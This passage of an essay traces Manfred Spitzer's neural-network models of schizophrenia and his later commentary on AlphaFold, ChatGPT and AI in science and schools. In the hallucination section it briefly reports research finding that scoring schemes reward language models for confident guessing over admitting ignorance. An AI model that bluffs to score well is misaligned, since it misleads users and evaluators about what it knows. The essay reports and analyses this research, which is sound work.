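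Spitzer applied this to word meanings. After "lemon", "sour" is the signal and "sweet" is part of the noise. With low gain, "sweet" becomes too active and is more likely to enter the next sentence. In the table, the output for the noise rises from 0.12 to 0.27 while the output for the signal falls. A loss of gain should therefore increase indirect priming without increasing direct priming, which fits the pooled results better than a general excess of activation would.

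Some experimental evidence also supports this explanation. In 1996 Udo Kischka, Spitzer and colleagues gave healthy volunteers L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and found less indirect priming than with a placebo.

Antipsychotic drugs pose a difficulty for the idea that too little dopamine causes thought disorder. They block dopamine receptors, so they should make the symptom worse, but they usually reduce it. The usual answer is that dopamine can be low in one part of the brain and high in another. *Prefrontal Dopamine Signaling in Schizophrenia* (2007) describes a model of this type, in which weak dopamine signalling in the prefrontal cortex shifts the balance between two kinds of receptor, which makes the signal less distinct.

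Spitzer's own theory attributes delusions to excess dopamine. In his account, the excess makes unimportant things seem significant, and the patient develops a delusion to make sense of them. Repeated false signals then change what the brain has learned, so the delusion becomes chronic. Spitzer published the theory in 1995, and *Geist im Netz* has a section on the subject. *Die Entdeckung der Bedeutung von Bedeutung*, a 2024 article, credits him with originating it. Most psychiatrists know the idea as "aberrant salience" from a 2003 paper by Shitij Kapur. *Aberrant Salience, Information Processing, and Dopaminergic Signaling* (Howes, Hird and colleagues, 2020) places the excess in the striatum, deep in the brain.

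The two theories are compatible if the excess and the shortage of dopamine are in different places. But a theory that allows both can fit almost any finding about dopamine unless it specifies in advance where each should occur.

### Is the problem in working memory?

Low gain can also weaken working memory, the ability to keep information available for a few seconds. Take a neuron that excites itself, with a weight of 6 and a threshold of 3, so that its input is six times its last output minus three. (These numbers are an illustration and not from the book.)

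| Initial activity | After five steps at *G* = 1 | After five steps at *G* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

At full gain, the neuron stays near "on" or "off" after the original input has gone. At half gain, it drifts towards 0.5 from either state, so the information about how it started is lost.

In both the book and his 1997 review in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, Spitzer therefore used one mechanism, a poor ratio of signal to noise, to explain both loosened associations and weakened working memory. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber had located the fault more narrowly. In their 1992 simulations, they lowered the gain only in the part of the network that held the context, which they identified with the prefrontal cortex. This reproduced a mistake that patients make with sentences like "You can't keep chickens without a pen". By the time they reach "pen", they have lost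 the context of chickens and think of the writing instrument.

The two versions make different predictions about priming. A fault in the network of words should make priming abnormal even at short intervals, while a fault in holding on to the context should leave priming normal at first and too weak later. Barch and colleagues, who included Cohen and Servan-Schreiber, tested this at five intervals with 100 patients with schizophrenia, ten people with depression and 28 healthy people. The patients with schizophrenia showed normal priming at every interval shorter than 950 milliseconds, but less than the healthy group at 950. Patients on higher doses of medication showed more priming at the shorter intervals. Earlier studies may therefore have measured an effect of the drugs, since doctors tend to prescribe more medication to patients with more obvious symptoms.

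This is good evidence against a general fault in how activity spreads between words. It has little bearing on Spitzer's main finding, because the words in these pairs were directly related.

Other results support the explanation based on the network of words. Aloia and colleagues report that two measures of word knowledge and retrieval explained 43% of the variation in thought disorder among their patients, more than any measure of attention or planning. People with poor working memory after frontal-lobe injuries also don't typically develop thought disorder. In *Language Network Dysfunction and Formal Thought Disorder in schizophrenia*, Palaniyappan, Homan and Alonso-Sanchez reviewed brain-imaging research up to 2022 and could not say which fault comes first. Most researchers had examined only language areas, and none had directly tested the rival explanations against each other.

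### Attractors and hearing voices

The self-exciting neuron at full gain has two stable states. A larger network with feedback can have many, called attractors, and each can serve as a memory. In the simplest version, devised by the physicist John Hopfield, every neuron is either +1 or −1. The network stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) with a weight of +1 between neurons that have the same value in the pattern and −1 between neurons that differ. If the input is the damaged pattern (+1, +1, −1, +1), the fourth neuron receives −1 from each of the others, a total of −3, and switches to −1. The other three stay as they are, so the network has restored the memory.

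This only works if the network doesn't store too many patterns. With random patterns, the limit is about 14 per hundred neurons. Beyond that, the network often settles into mixtures that match none of its memories.

A review of *Fundamentals of Neural Network Modeling* identifies a 1987 report by Ralph Hoffman as the first on neural network modelling of psychiatric symptoms. Overload of this kind was central to the report. Hoffman later studied networks that lose too many connections. Groups of neurons in them can become so isolated that they keep producing the same output whatever the input. He compared this to hearing voices, where patients perceive speech that nobody has produced.

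Pruning is a plausible cause because the cortex naturally loses many synapses during adolescence, and schizophrenia often begins soon afterwards. Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan tested the idea in 1997, a year after the book came out, with a network that recognised words in continuous speech. Removing up to 65% of the connections in its working memory improved its performance. When more were removed, it recognised fewer words and began to report words during silence. Simulating the death of whole neurons didn't cause any false words. Because only one of the two kinds of damage produced false words, the model is easier to test than one in which any damage would produce them.

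Genetic evidence later made excessive pruning more credible. Aswin Sekar and colleagues (2016) traced part of the inherited risk of schizophrenia to variants of the gene C4, and found that the gene helps remove synapses in mice. But this doesn't show that losing synapses causes people to hear voices. The model also leaves out much of the experience, since patients often hear a particular person commenting on what they do or insulting them, while the network only produced stray words.

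Attractors offer another explanation for the priming results. Rolls and colleagues (2008), in *Computational Models of Schizophrenia*, argued that attractors are less stable in the disorder, which would make short-term memory unreliable. Lerner, Bentin and Shriki (2012), in *Excessive Attractor Instability Accounts for Semantic Priming in Schizophrenia*, built a network in which each concept is an attractor and related concepts share some active neurons. Its synapses weaken with use, so the network eventually moves from one concept to another, usually a related one.

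The model simulates schizophrenia by making synapses weaken with use about a quarter faster. After the prime "lion", the network moves on sooner to "tiger", which prepares it for "stripes" and produces indirect priming at short intervals. At long intervals, it has often moved too far from "lion" for that word to prime even a directly related one. The model reproduces both the increased priming that Spitzer found at short intervals and the reduced priming that Barch and colleagues found at long ones.

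It does this without lowering the gain, so a successful simulation can't establish how the brain produces a symptom. Lerner and colleagues mention earlier models that explain excessive priming by too much activation or too much pruning. Spitzer accepted that a simulation is not proof. To choose between the models, researchers need cases where the models' predictions differ, such as the effect of L-dopa or the course of priming over longer intervals.

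### Phantom limbs, dementia and autism

After an amputation, many people still feel the missing limb, and some feel a touch on the face as a touch on the lost hand. Spitzer and three colleagues simulated this in 1995. They trained a self-organising feature map, in which neighbouring neurons come to respond to similar inputs, and then removed part of its input. The neurons that had represented the missing part no longer matched any input closely enough to win the competition to respond, but random activity, which the damaged nerves might supply, occasionally made them win. Their weights then shifted towards the inputs that still arrived, and a neuron that used to respond to the hand began to respond to the face.

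This is an elegant explanation of why a map would reorganise, but the hand's map may not change much after an amputation. Hunter Schone and colleagues (2025) scanned three people before a planned arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. When the patients tried to move their missing fingers, the map of the hand looked much as it had before, and the area for the lips had not expanded into it. Phantom sensations may therefore occur because the old map survives rather than because a neighbouring area has taken it over.

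The book also has a section on a network model of Alzheimer's disease. In Michael Hasselmo's well-known model from the same period, old memories interfere with the storage of new ones until connections strengthen out of control. The book discusses autism too. For this condition, Ira Cohen proposed that a network with too many neurons memorises its examples well but generalises badly to new ones. He also wrote a chapter on autism for Stein and Ludik's *Neural networks and psychopathology* (1998).

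### Computational psychiatry since the book

In 2000 the reviewer of *Fundamentals of Neural Network Modeling* found a computational model for almost every psychiatric disorder but only "a handful (or two)" of psychiatrists working on such models, and concluded that "there really is no field". Computational psychiatry is now a field with its own journal and conferences. Its researchers fit models to each person's choices in an experiment, for example to estimate how quickly that person learns, more often than they damage a network and look for a resemblance to patients.

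Research on hallucinations has benefited from this approach. Albert Powers and colleagues (2017) repeatedly paired a visual pattern with a faint tone, then sometimes showed the pattern alone. People who hear voices were more likely to report a tone that wasn't there, and according to the fitted model, they relied more on expectation than on what reached their ears. Katharina Schmack and colleagues (2021) trained mice on a similar task and found that extra dopamine in the striatum made them report absent sounds more confidently. This account attributes false perceptions to overly strong expectations, whereas Hoffman's attributes them to missing connections. Both could be true, because a network that has lost connections may have little besides expectation to rely on.

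Progress on thought disorder has been slower, partly because clinicians don't agree on how to measure it. Palaniyappan and colleagues note that one rating scale has 23 items and another has seven, and that some scales count how often a feature occurs while others rate its consequences. In December 2025, Voppel, Ciampelli and colleagues were still studying how far such scales cover the same things (*Analysis of conceptual overlap among formal thought disorder rating scales in psychosis*). Many researchers now use language models to measure how closely successive words or sentences in a patient's speech are related. This measure is more consistent, but it doesn't explain the disorder.

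None of these models guides routine treatment as of 2026. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first antipsychotic in decades to work by a new mechanism. It acts on acetylcholine receptors instead of blocking dopamine. Psychiatrists became interested in its active ingredient, xanomeline, because it had reduced psychotic symptoms in a trial with Alzheimer's patients.

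## What did Spitzer carry over into his writing on modern AI?

Spitzer had once used neural networks to understand the brain. In the foreword to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, he writes that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft now use them to analyse the behaviour of a large part of humanity, partly to aim advertising at individuals. Brain researchers still use them too, he adds, for example to work out from a brain scan what a person is seeing or thinking. His articles on AI in the journal *Nervenheilkunde* often explain the technology with ideas from *Geist im Netz*, sometimes without mentioning the book.

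### From Go to proteins

In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo, a network built by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Spitzer wrote about the match within weeks in *Go und die Moral in Südkorea* (2016). Six of his 13 references are *New Scientist* reports, some about the fear that AlphaGo's victory caused in South Korea. The only one of his own books he cites is *Selbstbestimmen* (2003).

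Five years later, Spitzer (2021) makes the link to brain research explicit. In *Psychiatrie im dritten Jahrzehnt des 21. Jahrhunderts*, he writes that learning computers work much like learning brains. He also recalls DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, telling thousands of neuroscientists in 2017 that AI is basically applied brain research. This reverses the approach of the 1996 book, which used networks to help explain the brain. The claim has some basis, since artificial neurons began as idealised nerve cells. But Spitzer attributes the recent progress mainly to faster computers and better learning algorithms, neither of which depends on resembling the brain.

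The most specific idea Spitzer carried over from the book is Elman's idea of starting small, which he applies to AlphaFold2, a DeepMind network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Its engineers built in the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. If one atom is 3 ångströms from a second and the second is 4 from a third, the first and third can be at most 7 apart. In a 2022 survey of AI in research, Spitzer asks why the network hadn't learned this rule itself when it had learned far more complicated relationships. He answers that it was trained only on very complex structures. If it had begun with three atoms and then moved on to a few more, he argues, it would have learned about triangles early on.

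He states this as a fact, but it is a conjecture, and starting small had already done badly when Rohde and Plaut repeated Elman's simulations. A shortage of examples is a simpler explanation. AlphaFold2 had only about 180,000 measured structures to learn from, so it made sense to supply some of the geometry. In 2025, Yuyang Wang and colleagues at Apple left the triangle machinery out of their network SimpleFold and trained it on millions of structures, and it came close to the best existing systems. (Most of those structures were predictions by earlier networks, so SimpleFold may have learned some of its geometry from them second-hand.)

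### A network that learned

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In *ChatGPT*, Spitzer (2023) writes that it is essentially not a computer program, because the network learned its abilities from examples rather than having them programmed. *Geist im Netz* opens with the same contrast between stored instructions and weights. The 2023 book also introduces AI with the small network from *Geist im Netz* that tells patterns A, B and C apart, before going on to the "exclusive or".

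The contrast is right about where the abilities come from, but it understates the developers' role. ChatGPT also needs ordinary programs to multiply inputs by weights. Spitzer also describes how OpenAI, its developer, paid people to hold practice conversations in which they played both the user and the chatbot. He thinks this extra training is why OpenAI didn't soon have to shut ChatGPT down, as Microsoft and Facebook had done with earlier chatbots when users got them to produce hate and pornography.

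Spitzer also explains that the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, the model on which ChatGPT was based, simply mean 175 billion synapses. This is fine as a first approximation, because most parameters play the same role as the weights in his 1996 examples. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which is roughly 90 to 900 times as many connections as GPT-3 has.

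But the comparison leaves out the transformer design, which was new. Spitzer explains the "transformer" in ChatGPT's name as something that reshapes text, for example from German into English. The word refers to a network design that calculates afresh for every text how strongly each word should draw on each of the earlier ones. These strengths act like temporary connections and are not among the 175 billion. They allow a model to connect words that are far apart. Spitzer mentions that ability, with a joke about Kant sentences whose subject and predicate are two pages apart, but the networks of 1996 don't explain it.

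### Can anyone know why it answers as it does?

Spitzer draws his boldest conclusion from the same number: people cannot know why a network does something. He asks readers to imagine all 175 billion values written one below another, and says there is nothing there to understand, whatever one means by understanding. According to Spitzer, the networks don't know why they do something either.

Two years earlier Spitzer had been more careful. A network had learned to predict from chest X-rays which patients would die within twelve years, and a coloured map indicated that it relied mostly on the shoulder blades. Spitzer commented that nobody knew why this worked, and that one could try to find out how such networks do what they do, but that success was uncertain. By 2023 he was calling it impossible and gave only the size of the network as his argument, although the map had already partly shown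 how one such network made its predictions.

A network's size alone doesn't determine whether we can understand it. The brain has far more synapses than GPT-3 has weights, yet *Geist im Netz* makes many claims about what particular neurons represent. We also don't have to read every weight to understand a network. In the "exclusive or" example, "both inputs are active" completely describes what the hidden neuron detects. Understanding large networks depends on whether they allow descriptions like this.

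Researchers can, to a considerable extent, explain why a language model gives a certain answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, examined how one version of Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between the question and the answer "Austin", they found activity that stood for Texas. They confirmed its role by replacing it with activity that stood for California, which made the model answer "Sacramento". However, their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

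More recently, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are treated separately. Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Most researchers had assumed that neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts. The two findings contradict what Spitzer wrote about ChatGPT, but they fit rather well with his teaching examples, where a hidden neuron comes to stand for the wolf or the grandmother.

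A large model's answer depends on a great many neurons together, so knowing what each one does doesn't yet explain the answer. Spitzer was wrong to say that nobody could know why ChatGPT gave its answers, though he would have been right to say that nobody knew why it gave most of them.

### Hallucinating machines

ChatGPT sometimes invents scientific references. Spitzer compares this with Hoffman's simulations, in which networks produced words without any corresponding input, and remarks that psychiatrists are very familiar with the phenomenon. He also sees a use for it, since researchers have let networks "hallucinate" proteins that don't exist in nature and then made some of them in the laboratory. But he writes that this takes experts who can test the results, and that ordinary users can't test ChatGPT's inventions in the same way.

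The comparison is a weak explanation of ChatGPT's inventions. Hoffman's networks went wrong because they had to store too much or had lost too many connections. ChatGPT has no such damage when it makes up a reference, and produces it the same way it produces a real one, by continuing a text plausibly.

Lindsey and colleagues found a more specific cause in Claude. By default, the model tends to decline questions about people, but activity that signals a familiar name turns this off. When the researchers triggered that activity artificially for an unknown name, the model made up facts about the person. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), also blame the way developers test models. If a correct answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, a model that always guesses will score better than one that admits it doesn't know. Neither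 cause has much to do with Hoffman's. In October 2023, Spitzer noted in passing that people now speak of chatbots hallucinating without much reference to psychiatry.

### Is ChatGPT useless for science?

Spitzer declares ChatGPT unusable in science because it is a matter of luck whether its texts are true. He adds that science depends on trust and transparency, which rules out software that nobody can understand, and that a machine can't take responsibility for a text.

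The same article contains a counterexample. When Dominik Sobania and colleagues gave ChatGPT 40 faulty computer programs, it repaired 31 of them, while two other tools based on neural networks repaired only about half. Spitzer explains this result by saying that ChatGPT is very useful when the truth either doesn't matter or is immediately obvious, as it is when a program either works or doesn't.

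This criterion has held up much better than the verdict. Mathematical proofs can also be checked, and by late 2026 AI had produced important ones. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof was available in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions, as "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (OpenAI, October 2026) describes. In the same month it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (Retraction Watch, October 2026). Spitzer was right to warn that future versions would offer no guarantee of truth either, but mathematicians don't need a guarantee from a proof's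 author if they can check the proof.

Spitzer had been closer to this view in 2022. In his survey, he recalls how Wolfgang Haken presented his colleagues in 1976 with a proof that four colours are enough for any map. A computer had needed more than 1,000 hours to check about 100,000 cases. The audience applauded politely, since many felt uneasy about a proof that no person could follow. Spitzer points out that computers do routine work more reliably than tired people, and asks whether people have to be able to think something for it to be true. He also reports that Adam Wagner used a neural network on a five-year-old laptop to refute five conjectures.

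Spitzer was reassured because people had always checked a network's suggestions. With Lean, people have to check only that the formal statement means what they think it means, while a program checks the steps of the proof by following explicit rules. In 1996 Spitzer had presented such programs as the opposite of neural networks. Mathematicians now combine the two, using a network to find a proof and a rule-based program to verify it.

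### "THE CAT" and the cuneiform tablets

He was also more generous towards networks that fill gaps in ancient texts. *Keilschrift, KI und Hermeneutik* (Spitzer, 2023) describes how a team in Jerusalem trained a language model to restore missing signs on Akkadian clay tablets. Because too few tablets had been transcribed, the team used a model already trained on 104 other languages. For about 89% of the signs that the researchers had hidden, the right sign was among the model's five best guesses. Without the other languages, the rate was almost 30% lower. Training on the other languages alone worked better than training on Akkadian alone.

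Spitzer illustrates the principle with a picture of the words "THE CAT", in which the middle letters of both words have the same shape. Most people read an H in the first word and an A in the second without noticing. They need the letters to recognise the word, and the word to recognise the letters. This is a small version of the hermeneutic circle, the old puzzle of how one can understand the parts of a text before the whole. Spitzer's solution is that understanding begins with an incomplete guess, which improves the next one.

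In the 2023 book, Spitzer prints the picture again and credits it to *Geist im Netz*. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge had already used it in 1955, and *Parallel Distributed Processing* reproduced it in 1986.

Here Spitzer stays closest to his 1996 method. He treats the network as a model of how people understand, and is delighted that one can now measure how much prior knowledge contributes. But his old caution about simulations still applies, because the experiment shows only that knowledge of other languages helps a network fill gaps, and philologists may use their knowledge quite differently.

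### The warnings come from elsewhere

When Spitzer writes about the dangers of AI, he draws very little on his work with networks. On military uses, *Digital, automatisch* (Spitzer, 2021) cites programmes of the US military research agency DARPA, a United Nations report on Libya, and press articles about Israeli and Turkish drones. His 2023 book, which has a chapter on the military, discusses drone swarms again.

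When Spitzer wrote about politics and manipulation in October 2023, he relied on articles from that summer and autumn. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI gets harder to regulate the longer governments wait. Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane had described in *Science* how chatbots can entrench false beliefs. People ask a question when they are uncertain and curious, and the answer removes both feelings. It then becomes part of what they know and affects how they interpret later information. They are also inclined to trust a machine that seems knowledgeable and impartial. Spitzer also cited older experiments on how readily people treat things as persons. In one, participants rated a computer more favourably if they typed their rating into that computer itself, as though they wanted to be polite to it.

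He could have made a similar argument from *Geist im Netz*, but he didn't. If the learning constant falls with experience, early examples change a learner more than later ones, so it matters a great deal who supplies the early ones.

Spitzer concludes that we should worry less about AI than about what people might use it for. This is sensible for drones and propaganda, but it fits badly with his point that nobody programs a network's abilities, because a network can then learn something nobody wanted. In an example he gives himself, a system in US health care learned to estimate patients' needs from what their treatment had cost. Since less money had gone to black patients, it rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients, which its users did not intend.

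### Learning to think

Spitzer's advice on AI depends on who is using it. In an interview by Moroder, *Digitale Medien bewirken ein höheres Demenzrisiko im Alter*, he expects AI to improve medicine, perhaps by talking to a patient for two or three hours and giving the doctor a short summary. But he argues that young people have to do their own thinking to learn to think, just as they have to play the violin to learn it. According to stol.it, he told an audience that he very much hoped schools would not use AI. He had made a similar point about essays in 2023, calling writing an important form of thinking and pointing out that nobody integrates cars into sports lessons.

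The idea probably comes from the book's account of learning, although Spitzer doesn't say so. Under Hebb's rule, a learner's connections change only through the activity of the learner's own neurons. The correction rule supports him less, because a chatbot could be the teacher it requires. The learner still has to produce an answer for the teacher to correct. The two rules are therefore an argument against letting a machine answer for the learner, but not against letting it correct the learner's attempts.

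Spitzer also connects AI with "digital dementia", the subject of his bestseller *Digitale Demenz* (2012). In the interview with Moroder, he compares dementia to a descent, which takes longer from Mount Everest than from a sand dune. He argues that digital media harm education, so people start the descent from a lower height and have a higher risk of dementia in old age. Researchers widely accept that less education goes with a higher risk of dementia, but the claim that digital media harm education is disputed.

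In *Digitale Demenz?* (2014), Markus Appel and Constanze Schreiner compared popular claims about the internet with the results of meta-analyses, which pool many studies. They found that most of the alarming claims, including those about learning with computers, did not match the evidence. Spitzer rejected their conclusions in the same journal in 2015, and they replied that his inferences were mistaken.

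Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) pooled 57 studies with more than 400,000 middle-aged and older adults. Those who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. This may be because healthy people find computers easier to use. Most of the participants grew up without computers, so the finding can't refute a claim about childhood, but it does make a general warning that digital media cause dementia hard to defend.

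Studies of AI and learning give more support to Spitzer's sentence about thinking than to his wish to keep AI out of schools. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics. Spitzer had praised Bastani's system for coronavirus tests at the Greek border in a 2022 discussion of AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A second version of the chatbot gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of solutions. Students who used it did 127% better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

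At Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that physics students learned more in less time with a carefully designed AI tutor than in a class with active exercises. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. All these learners were teenagers or adults, so the experiments don't show how AI affects learning in children under 14, for whom Spitzer thinks no digital media at all would be best.
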